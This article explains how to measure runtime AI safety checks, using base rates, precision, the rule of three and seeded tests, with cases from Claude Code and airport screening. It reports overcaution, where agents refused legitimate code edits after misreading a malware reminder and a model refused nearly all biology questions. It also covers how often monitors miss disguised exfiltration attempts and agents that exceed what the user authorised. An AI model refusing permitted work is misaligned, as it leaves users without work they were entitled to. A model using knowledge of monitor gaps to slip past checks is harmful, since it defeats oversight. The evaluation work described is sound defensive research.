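# Measuring the hidden costs of runtime safety checks that rarely find anything

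## What runtime safety checks do and where their costs fall

A runtime safety check is an automatic or human check that acts while an AI model is in use, rather than during training or testing before release. Some checks add a warning to the text that the model reads. Others screen requests and block those that look risky, or pause the work until a person approves the next step. AI companies run these checks because training does not remove every harmful behaviour and because some users try to misuse the models.

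Nearly everything that passes through a runtime safety check is harmless. A check may act thousands of times for each harm it stops, and each action takes a little money, time or attention. These small costs are spread over many people, most of whom never report them, while the harm is rare and hard to observe when a check prevents it. As a result, checks are easily added even though it is hard to tell later whether they were worth having.

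### The malware reminder in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic in which a Claude model reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. Until May 2026, the program attached to every file the model read a short reminder to consider whether the file was malware. Under the reminder, the model could analyse malware and explain how it worked, but had to refuse to "improve or augment the code".

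The sentence is presumably meant to stop someone from opening a malicious program in Claude Code and asking for a better version. But "the code" is ambiguous. It could mean only malware, in which case the sentence restricts almost nobody, or the code in whatever file the model has just opened, in which case a coding agent cannot do its job.

In April 2026, a user reported in issue 49363 on Claude Code's public GitHub tracker that models were acting on the reminder's broader meaning. Three of the user's five subagents (further instances of a model that the main agent starts for parts of a job) refused to edit a legitimate project. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate extends from about 15% to 95%, and even that range assumes the runs were independent. The report is good evidence that the reminder could stop harmless work, but very weak evidence of how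 often it did.

A second user described the same fault in *Regression*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News in late April 2026. This user was running Claude Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic service. The agent used time and tokens (the fragments of text by which usage is metered and billed) examining each file. It correctly concluded that the file was not malware, but then interpreted the reminder as forbidding it to write any code, and quit. Anthropic charged for each session. Because the agent had classified the files correctly, the fault lies in the wording of the instruction rather than in the model's ability to recognise malware.

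It is less clear why the refusals began when they did. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 that same month. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the model takes instructions literally where earlier models read them loosely or skipped parts. It could have started following a badly worded sentence that older models had mostly ignored. That explanation does not fit well with Anthropic's account, which links the trouble to "legacy models".

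According to the product's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic removed the reminder from Claude Code on May 1 because it could cause "spurious refusals" and needless remarks that a file was not malware. Anthropic seems not to have replied on the GitHub issue. Nine days before the removal, it had fixed a narrower fault in which subagents running a different model from the main agent wrongly flagged file reads with a malware warning. An outside source corroborates the removal. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a list that a software company extracts from each release, included the reminder on April 17, at 87 tokens against the reporter's estimate of about 400, but no longer included it by June 22. The changelog entry concerns Claude Code's file-reading tool, so it does not establish what happened in Managed Agents, and it gives no figure for malware that the reminder had stopped.

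### Three kinds of check

The malware reminder was an in-context safeguard, a check that works by adding text to what the model reads. An ordinary event, such as opening a file, can trigger this kind of check even if nothing has assessed the file. Other triggers are more selective. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before a conversation, when an automatic detector finds that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. In both cases, the outcome depends on how the model interprets the added text, which doesn't block anything by itself.

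Who pays for inserted text depends on the billing. A customer on metered billing pays for the reminder and all the reasoning it triggers. On a flat subscription, the provider absorbs more of the cost, although usage limits pass some of it back to the user. One commenter in *Regression* called the malware reminder an insurance policy that Anthropic took out for itself and users paid for. That seems right to the extent that customers did pay, but malware mostly hurts third parties, so a reminder that worked would protect many people besides Anthropic.

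Inserted text can also interfere with other safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic fixed false warnings of prompt injection that harmless updates from Claude Code's own system had set off. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read.

Unlike a reminder, a classifier assesses a particular request, output or action and flags it if it appears risky. Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning Claude models, and can run several at once during a conversation, each to detect one type of violation. When a classifier flags something, the company can steer the response with extra instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. A pattern of violations can lead to a warning or the loss of the user's account.

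A flagged request can also go to a different model, which is called a fallback when that model is less capable. From October 30, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code sends flagged requests to another model under certain settings that previously led to a refusal. From November 4, subagents stop instead of switching models if the user has chosen to decide about each switch. On November 6, Anthropic changed what the main agent is told when safeguards stop a subagent. The main agent should now retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user, and should not do the work itself. A single flag can therefore lead to a second attempt or interrupt the user.

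The AI company pays for screening. Anthropic describes screening trillions of input and output tokens while having to limit both the computing overhead and enforcement against harmless content. Wrong flags burden the users who receive them, and people in some occupations receive more than others. According to the documentation of the coding tool Cursor, in a copy at Tech Dev Notes (2026), Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards can limit responses to some legitimate security and defence tasks. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program get classifiers that block less. These users face fewer refusals but have to go through an application process.

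Approval prompts leave the judgement to a person. According to *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the product's standing instructions from early 2026, when the model attempts an action that the user's permission mode and settings do not automatically allow, the user is prompted to approve or deny it. After a denial, the model must not repeat the identical attempt. It should work out why the user objected and adjust, or ask if it cannot tell.

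A permission prompt takes the user's attention and stops the work until someone answers, which may be a long time if nobody is there. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic added a check that asked for permission before certain actions sent the user's account email address to the network. Six days later, the company narrowed the check to one type of command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt. Other changes in 2026 also reduce waiting. One tool scans past sessions for common read-only actions and proposes a list to approve in advance, and a setting introduced in November denies any action that would have waited for an answer, so that the work can continue. Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier makes many of these decisions for the user.

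### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Any check that makes a judgement about an item, whether the item is a request, an output or an action, has four possible outcomes.

| | The check flags the item | The check lets the item through |
|---|---|---|
| The item is harmful | Correct flag | Miss |
| The item is harmless | False positive | Correct pass |

Four rates follow from counting them:

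- The base rate is the share of all checked items that are in fact harmful: correct flags plus misses, divided by all items.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags: false positives divided by false positives plus correct passes.
- The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the check lets through: misses divided by misses plus correct flags.
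- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: correct flags divided by all flags.

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful requests and 500 of the harmless ones (the numbers are invented). The base rate is 0.01%. The false positive rate is 500 out of 99,990, or about 0.5%, and the miss rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Precision is 8 out of 508, or about 1.6%. Someone could say the classifier is wrong 0.5% of the time, counting harmless requests, or 98% of the time, counting flags, so a percentage quoted without its denominator is close to useless here.

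These definitions need some care with inserted text, because a reminder doesn't flag anything itself. The malware reminder triggered on every file, and the model had to judge whether the file was malware, so the reminder and the model should be scored together. Refusing to edit a legitimate project counts as a false positive. If the model remarks that a file is not malware and then works normally, the result is a correct pass, though the check still used tokens.

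A correct flag is beneficial only if it is a marginal catch, meaning it stops a harm that nothing else in the system would have stopped. When Claude Code still had the malware reminder, Piebald also listed a passage of the system prompt on refusing malicious requests. Anthropic had already described training its models to recognise attempts to create malicious code and running classifiers that could detect them. If the model had refused to improve a real piece of malware, the reminder would have been beneficial only if those other safeguards would have let the request through.

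### Rare flags and wrong flags

People say of two quite different checks that they "never find anything".

One kind of runtime safety check runs constantly and almost never flags anything. It uses tokens and computing on every item and adds delay, but it wrongly blocks hardly anyone. When it flags nothing, there may be no harm to find, or the check may be missing it. Reviewers cannot tell which from a log of flags, because a miss and a correct pass leave the same record.

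The other kind of check flags often, and its flags are nearly always wrong. Most of its cost falls on the people whose work it interrupts and on whoever reviews the flags. It is easier to study because researchers can sample its flags and count how many are correct. This measures the check's precision, but not how many problems it misses.

The hypothetical classifier above shows how the two get mixed up. It flags about one request in 200, which many people would call almost never, yet about 98% of its flags are wrong. At a million requests a day, that would be roughly 5,000 wrong flags. An evaluator should therefore start with counts of items, flags and correct flags, and calculate percentages from them.

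The same check can also be of either sort, depending on the model that reads it. The malware reminder added a small overhead to every file read for a user whose model took it as intended, but it often stopped legitimate work for the user who got three refusals in five runs. Measurements of an in-context safeguard therefore apply only to the models tested and need to be repeated for each new model.

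### The costs to measure

- Tokens and compute: inserted text, classifier runs and the reasoning that a reminder provokes all use computing that either the company or the customer pays for.
- Delay: the user waits while a classifier finishes, while the model reasons about a warning, or while a prompt goes unanswered.
- Quality of work: added text can draw the model's reasoning away from the task, so that the result is worse even though nothing blocked it.
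- Wrongful blocks: a harmless request ends in a refusal, or in an answer from a less capable model.
- Changed user behaviour: people reword their requests, switch checks off or look for ways round them, as did commenters in *Regression* who discussed patching the reminder out of the program.
- Worn-out reviewers: people who see one harmless alert after another pay less attention to each, a pattern known as alert fatigue, and may wave through the one that matters.

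## Working out how many flags are correct when harm is rare

A check's precision depends on the base rate, the miss rate and the false positive rate. When harm is rare, precision is usually far lower than people expect, because even a tiny share of the harmless items, wrongly flagged, can outnumber all the harmful ones.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's coding agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which are dangerous, and a classifier reviews each action before it runs. The classifier misses 17% of the dangerous actions and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. These two rates come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode. The other numbers are hypothetical.

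| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |
| All actions | about 4,083 | about 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

Only 83 of the 4,083 flags are correct, so precision is about 2%, even though the classifier is right about 99.6% of harmless actions.

To get the answer for any volume of traffic, write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate. The chance that an item is harmful and the check flags it is b × (1 − m). The chance that an item is harmless and the check flags it anyway is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

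precision = b(1 − m) ÷ (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given harm into the chance of harm given a flag. In the example, it gives 0.000083 ÷ (0.000083 + 0.0039996), or 2.0%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged action is harmful equal the odds that any action is harmful, multiplied by (1 − m) ÷ f. Here the multiplier is 0.83 ÷ 0.004, or about 207, so a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:9,999 to about 1:48. A flag is therefore strong evidence of harm, but most flagged actions are still harmless because harmful actions are so rare.

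Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| The classifier misses nothing | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| The false positive rate halves, to 0.2% | 83 | 2,000 | 4.0% |
| Ten times as many actions are dangerous | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| A tenth as many actions are dangerous | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

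Catching more dangerous actions barely affects precision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer test in which the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and missed 11%. Using a miss rate of 11% instead of 17% would raise precision from 2.0% to 2.2%.

The base rate is the input an evaluator is least likely to know. A tenfold error in it changes precision far more than the uncertainty in the two error rates does, as the last two rows of the table show. Anthropic measured the error rates on 52 dangerous actions and 10,000 ordinary ones, and precision ranges from about 1.3% with both rates at the unfavourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals to about 3% with both at the favourable ends. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-screening service, sensibly accounts for both uncertainties by calculating precision from the pessimistic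 end of each interval and repeating the calculation for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Using the pessimistic end also avoids reporting 100% precision when a small test happens to produce no false positives.

Anthropic reduced the false positive rate with a two-stage check. A quick first pass screens the actions, and a slower second pass rechecks only the ones it flagged. The first pass alone has a false positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. In the example, it would flag about 85,000 harmless actions and 93 dangerous ones, a precision of about 0.1%. The second pass would clear roughly 81,000 of the false flags but would also let through about ten more dangerous actions.

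### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades earlier. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

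The argument about break-ins starts from a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed that it produces a million audit records (log entries) a day and has at most two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million are then intrusive, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about 2% of its flags would be correct if its false positive rate were 1 in 1,000. For about two thirds of its flags to be correct, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of 100% lowers the share of correct flags only from about 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness is its ability to suppress false alarms.

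It is less clear how hard this requirement was to meet in practice. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared it with the published performance of several detectors. Some had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be correct. A few others nearly met the requirement.

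The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on a claim about how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson imagined a single security officer, with other duties, who would soon learn to ignore alarms that were nearly always false. Ten records make up one "event" in the model, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. An officer could in principle investigate them all. Axelsson thought this unlikely, but knew of no experiments with intrusion alarms and relied on studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants. If nobody has to read the flags, this claim no longer applies, and neither does much of the case that low precision makes a detector useless.

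Axelsson also described the fallacy in reverse. When harm is rare, nearly everything that a check lets through is harmless, however bad the check is, so a high percentage of correct passes is almost no evidence that the check works. In the million-action example, 99.998% of the actions that the classifier lets through are harmless. For a classifier that never flagged anything, the figure would still be 99.99%, because that is the share of all actions that are harmless.

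### Choosing a realistic base rate

Axelsson had to assume a base rate, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 115 million real alerts from four years of network monitoring at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The researchers sorted 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of these, or about 0.01%, and failed attacks caused another 27%. At least 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the software correctly matched a rule but the activity was innocent, such as a security test the centre had arranged. The researchers could not explain the rest.

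The precision of these alerts is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as harmful, and at least 27% if failed ones count too. An AI company also has to choose how to define harm. If a classifier flags exploit code in a request from someone testing their own systems, the flag is correct if the company defines harm as exploit code, but a false positive if it defines harm as an attack on someone else. An evaluator should settle the definition before counting anything, and use it for the base rate and both error rates.

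Published base rates for language models may not suit a particular check. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict harmful model behaviour, assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from studies of malicious user queries. The paper acknowledges that such queries are only a rough proxy for harmful behaviour by the model. The classifier in the million-action example would have a precision of 95% at a base rate of 8% and 68% at 1%, but it has a precision of 2% at 1 in 10,000.

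Test sets can mislead even more, because researchers fill them with harmful examples to have something to detect. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of an experiment, gives the counts for a stress test of automatic mode. Claude Code took 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old branches in a code repository, and 142 of those actions (56%) should have been blocked. The classifier correctly blocked 27 and wrongly blocked 22. Its precision was therefore 55%, which is far higher than 2% but about the same as picking actions at random would have achieved. The same counts give a miss rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 19.8%, much worse than Anthropic's figures. The odds multiplier is about 1, so a flag was no evidence of danger. The sample is small and another Claude model did much of the labelling, so the experiment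 is weak evidence about automatic mode in general, but it is a good reason not to quote precision from a test set.

A test set can still show which of two checks is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools that use language models to find false references in academic papers. At a base rate of 2%, only 4% of the flags from one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, would be correct, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that a reference is bad. Some other models caught at least 89% of the bad references but flagged so many good ones that their precision (the share of flags that are correct) was below 3%. The order of the tools by precision is the same at any base rate, because it depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. The number of wrong flags an editor must read also depends on the base rate.

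### Counting by action, session or user

The base rate also depends on what is counted. OpenAI describes ChatGPT conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicide as extremely rare. According to the company's figures, reported in heise's news article *ChatGPT*, about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a problem such as psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. The message rate is the right base rate for a check that judges individual messages, but a team estimating how many users might need help needs the user rate.

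The number of alerts also differs from the number of attacks. Of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues tied to successful attacks, 1,101 came from a single attack on a database server. Someone who counted alerts might conclude that the software had caught more than a thousand attacks in that period, when it had caught three. Axelsson's assumption of ten records per intrusion was a reasonable guess at the average, but one real attack can easily account for most of the total.

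For users of an AI agent, it is often more useful to measure false positives per session than per action. Even a false positive rate of 0.4% per action adds up over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance that 100 harmless actions all pass is 0.996^100, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one false block. That chance is about 4% with 10 checked actions and about 87% with 500.

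Only checked actions belong in this calculation. Automatic mode allows file reads and most edits inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, so in a session with several hundred actions, the classifier may check far fewer. Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 actions behind the 0.4% figure include these exempt ones. If they do, the rate for actions that reach the classifier is higher than 0.4%. In the experiment that BestHub summarises, for example, the false positive rate was 19.8% for all actions but 31.9% for those that reached the classifier.

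The 33% figure also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes in the same circumstances. By default, automatic mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A team that routinely sends files to its own cloud storage may therefore see the same harmless action blocked repeatedly until someone adds the storage to the settings, while a team that works only inside its repository may never see a block.

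Suppose the million daily actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each. The number of false flags stays at about 4,000 in each of these cases:

| How the false flags fall | Sessions with at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| Every session has the same false positive rate | 33% |
| Half of the false flags fall in a tenth of the sessions | 27% |
| All of the false flags fall in a tenth of the sessions | 10% |

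When false blocks cluster in fewer sessions, more users see none, but the rest see many more. In the most extreme case in the table, the affected sessions average four false blocks each. In automatic mode, three blocks in a row send the user back to approving actions by hand. False blocks alone would cause this in about 6 sessions in a million if errors were spread evenly and independently, but in about 600 in a million if all the errors fell in a tenth of the sessions.

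When false flags cluster, precision can also differ so much between sessions that the overall figure is accurate for none of them. If overall precision is 2%, and dangerous actions are spread evenly over all sessions while false flags fall in only a tenth of them, precision is 0.2% in those sessions and 100% in the rest.

The data cannot yet show how strong the clustering is in automatic mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions. That is well below 33%, even though it includes correct blocks. Clustering could explain the difference, but so could shorter sessions, because about 26 checked actions per session would give 10% with fully independent errors. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need the number of checked actions in each session and the number of false blocks,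 broken down by user and project.

Evidence for clustering is strong elsewhere. At the supercomputing centre, 2.3% of the targeted machines drew 55% of the alerts, and external security tests and logging failures caused most of the benign triggers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows a milder form in language models. Several monitors, each set to flag 1% of the harmless messages in one public collection of chats, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of those in another collection with the same settings. A false positive rate therefore depends on both the check and the population of users, so an evaluator should not assume that a rate measured on one product applies to another.

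The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, are a more severe case. Anthropic estimated at launch that they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model-testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. An average of 5% could mean that one user in 20 triggers the safeguards in every session and the other 19 never do. The affected group can also change. When Anthropic later redeployed the model with a new classifier, it warned of more flags on harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

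### Whether low precision means a bad check

It is tempting to conclude that a check with a precision of 2% is a bad check. Whether it is depends on what happens after a flag. The November 2026 study *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) contains a simple way to work this out. In its experiments, a flag on a model's reasoning adds a tag signalling low confidence. The tag can improve accuracy if the reasoning contains an error and reduce it if the reasoning was sound. If a correct flag gains an amount G and a false flag loses an amount L, acting on flags helps on average when

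precision × G > (1 − precision) × L

If a correct flag gains G and a false flag loses L, total gains and losses are equal when precision is L ÷ (G + L), which the study calls the break-even precision. If G and L are the same, flags must be right at least half the time to break even. At the 2% precision in the million-action example, a correct flag has to gain about 48 times as much as a false one loses. The study found that the break-even precision varied considerably between models, even for the same kind of intervention.

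In automatic mode, L is often small. Anthropic says a false positive leads to "a single retry", since the agent learns why its action was blocked and usually finds another way to do the job. Forty-eight retries seem acceptable if they prevent the deletion of a production database. If each false flag ended the session instead, the same classifier, with its 2% precision, might not be worth running, and Anthropic notes that this would be a serious problem for long tasks. The first pass of the two-stage check can tolerate an even lower precision, about 0.1% in the example, because a false flag there only triggers a second look by the classifier. That precision would be intolerable in an alarm.

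G can also be very large. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. That reasoning can justify very low precision, but it is easy to overuse, because a large enough harm would seem to excuse any number of false flags, including ones that do nothing to prevent it. Two months after launch, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests and still generally triggered on harmful content. Many of the earlier flags had apparently protected nobody. The original decision may still have been right, since the company says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months, but people with ordinary biology questions bore much of the burden in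 the meantime.

Low precision most strongly suggests a bad check when a person must read every flag, which is the situation Axelsson had in mind. False flags then take up that person's time and also cause alert fatigue. Even so, there are options between obeying every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models a policy of waiting for some time before acting on a signal. In its simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

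A poor check can also have high precision, since the easiest way to raise precision is to flag only the most obvious cases. Suppose a stricter version of the classifier catches 10 of the 100 dangerous actions and makes 10 false flags. Its precision is 50%, but it misses 73 dangerous actions that the original would have caught. The original makes 3,990 more false flags, so it is the better choice whenever stopping one dangerous action matters more than avoiding about 55 false flags, a tradeoff that precision doesn't measure. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, addressed the same difficulty by combining error rates and costs into a single expected cost, then looking for the detector setting that minimized it.

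Precision also counts every correct flag equally, including flags on requests the model would have refused anyway. In at least one class of test requests, the monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered.

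## Finding out why a check finds nothing

Some checks run for months without a correct flag. Their precision is then zero, or undefined if they never flag anything, and neither result explains why they found no real problems. There are four main explanations, and several can apply to the same check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| There is no harm to find | The check catches planted examples, and reviewers find no harm in the traffic it let through | Audit of unflagged traffic |
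| The check misses the harm | Planted examples get past the check, and reviewers find harm in the traffic it let through | Seeded test, which plants known harmful examples |
| Another safeguard stops the harm first | The check catches examples given to it directly, but removing it from the whole system lets nothing more through | Running the system with and without the check |
| The check deters people from trying | Attempts become rarer once people know about the check | Staggered rollout |

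### What zero catches prove

If a check has examined 10,000 items and caught nothing, the 95% upper limit on its true catch rate is about 3 in 10,000. For a true rate of p, the chance of catching nothing in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons against calling a technique safe just because nothing has gone wrong so far, and credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

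The rule gives an upper limit on the rate of catches, but an evaluator usually wants to know the rate of harm. Catches occur at the rate b × (1 − m), where b is the base rate of harm and m is the check's miss rate, so the upper limit on b is 3 ÷ (n × (1 − m)).

| Miss rate | Upper limit on harm after no catches in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 17% | 3.6 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 6 in 10,000 |
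| 81% | 16 in 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit |

Without an estimate of the miss rate, zero catches therefore prove nothing about harm. Even the best case in the table is weak for a busy product, since 3 in 10,000 is 300 dangerous actions a day if the product takes a million. In the earlier example, where one action in 10,000 was dangerous and the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, the chance of no catches is 44% over 10,000 actions and about 1 in 4,000 over 100,000 actions.

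The rule also assumes that the checks are independent. If the 10,000 actions came from 100 sessions, and harm tends to affect either all of a session or none of it, the evaluator has closer to 100 independent observations, and the limit is about 3% of sessions.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the harm can distort later decisions that rely on it. The limit is 3 in 1,000 for a check with no catches in 1,000 items, but 3 in a million for one with no catches in a million. Anyone who treated these limits as the harm being stopped would value the less tested check a thousand times more per item.

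Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known. Suppose experience with similar products, equivalent to about 100,000 observations, suggests one catch in 100,000 items. Another 10,000 items without a catch should lower that estimate only slightly, to about 0.9 in 100,000. The rule of three, which ignores that experience, gives an upper limit more than 30 times as high.

### Making sure the check is running

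A check can find nothing because it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no records of flags to review.

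Wrong flags help reveal such a fault. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions should produce about 40 flags in 10,000 harmless actions. If it produces none, it has probably stopped running or stopped recording. A check that almost never wrongly flags anything gives no such warning, so someone has to send a known harmful example through the live system from time to time.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message that people had sent on the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 transcripts and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

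This is fair evidence that there was little harm to find, but it has two gaps. First, by the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts are consistent with misuse in up to about 10% of the red-teaming group. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors, which makes that group a good place to hide. Second, The Next Web doesn't mention any sampling of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

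### Running a seeded test

Real incidents are the best examples for a seeded test, but they are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions for its test of automatic mode, because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in an employee's session and someone to notice and label it. The company added 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside the user's environment, many of them disguised.

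Examples should also vary in difficulty and in the kind of harm. Three hundred versions of one attack mostly test whether the check recognises that attack. Airports face the same problem when they test baggage screeners. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large collection of items representative of what screeners must find, and accounting for each item's angle, what covers it and how cluttered the bag is. For a coding agent, the equivalent factors might be how far the user's request seems to authorise an action and how much ordinary work surrounds it.

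The next step is to hide the examples in ordinary traffic. A tester can insert a harmful action into a copy of a real session, or send it through the live system and intercept it after the check decides, so that it never runs. Either way, the tester needs a separate list of the planted items to keep them out of the product's statistics and to protect the account of any user whose session contained one.

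Each example should take the same route as real traffic, because some actions, such as most edits inside the user's project in automatic mode, never reach the check. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which first reported the stress test with the 81% miss rate, attributes much of that rate to such edits. A tester who sent every example straight to the classifier would not have discovered that these edits bypass it.

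The number of examples needed depends on how small a miss rate the evaluator needs to rule out. If the check catches all of 300 examples, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 examples, and a test with 30 can only establish that the miss rate is below about 10%. When the check misses some examples, the evaluator can use an ordinary confidence interval. For example, nine misses out of 52, about the 17% that Anthropic reported, give an interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

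These limits apply only to harm that resembles the examples. In Anthropic's test, the same classifier missed 17% of the real actions and 5.7% of the synthetic ones, a difference too large to be chance. This may be partly because the two sets contained different kinds of harm. In most of the real actions, Claude went further than the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Sending secrets to an unknown address is easier to judge, because hardly any user would want it.

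Synthetic examples can also be harder to catch than real ones, particularly if an expert designs them to get past the check. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, made such examples in a two-week pilot. According to its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), staff inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic recommendations for each weakness they found. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

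Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had worked from, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because a developer can fix the particular examples it has been shown without improving anything else. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the reported changes imply a new miss rate of about 8%, so most of the improvement extended to them. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The result is much stronger as a comparison of the two versions. Apollo Research expects to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new version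 of a check or when models become riskier.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was a projection.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), compared about 1.2 million projections at a European airport with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. Overall, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projections. Projection was therefore a good way to compare screeners,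 but it underestimated how many real threats they would miss.

One likely reason is that some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, about a third of which contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. A screener can score well by learning to spot such flaws. A classifier could do much the same if all the planted examples came from one generator and shared its phrasing, so testers should check whether a simple program can tell the planted items from ordinary traffic by style alone.

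Familiar or easy examples also make a test less informative over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a larger share of projections over four years, and the number of projections needed to tell screeners apart with acceptable reliability rose from 93 to 189. The researchers could not determine whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. A perfect score on 300 examples may also mean that the examples were too easy or familiar, especially if the check's developers have used them before.

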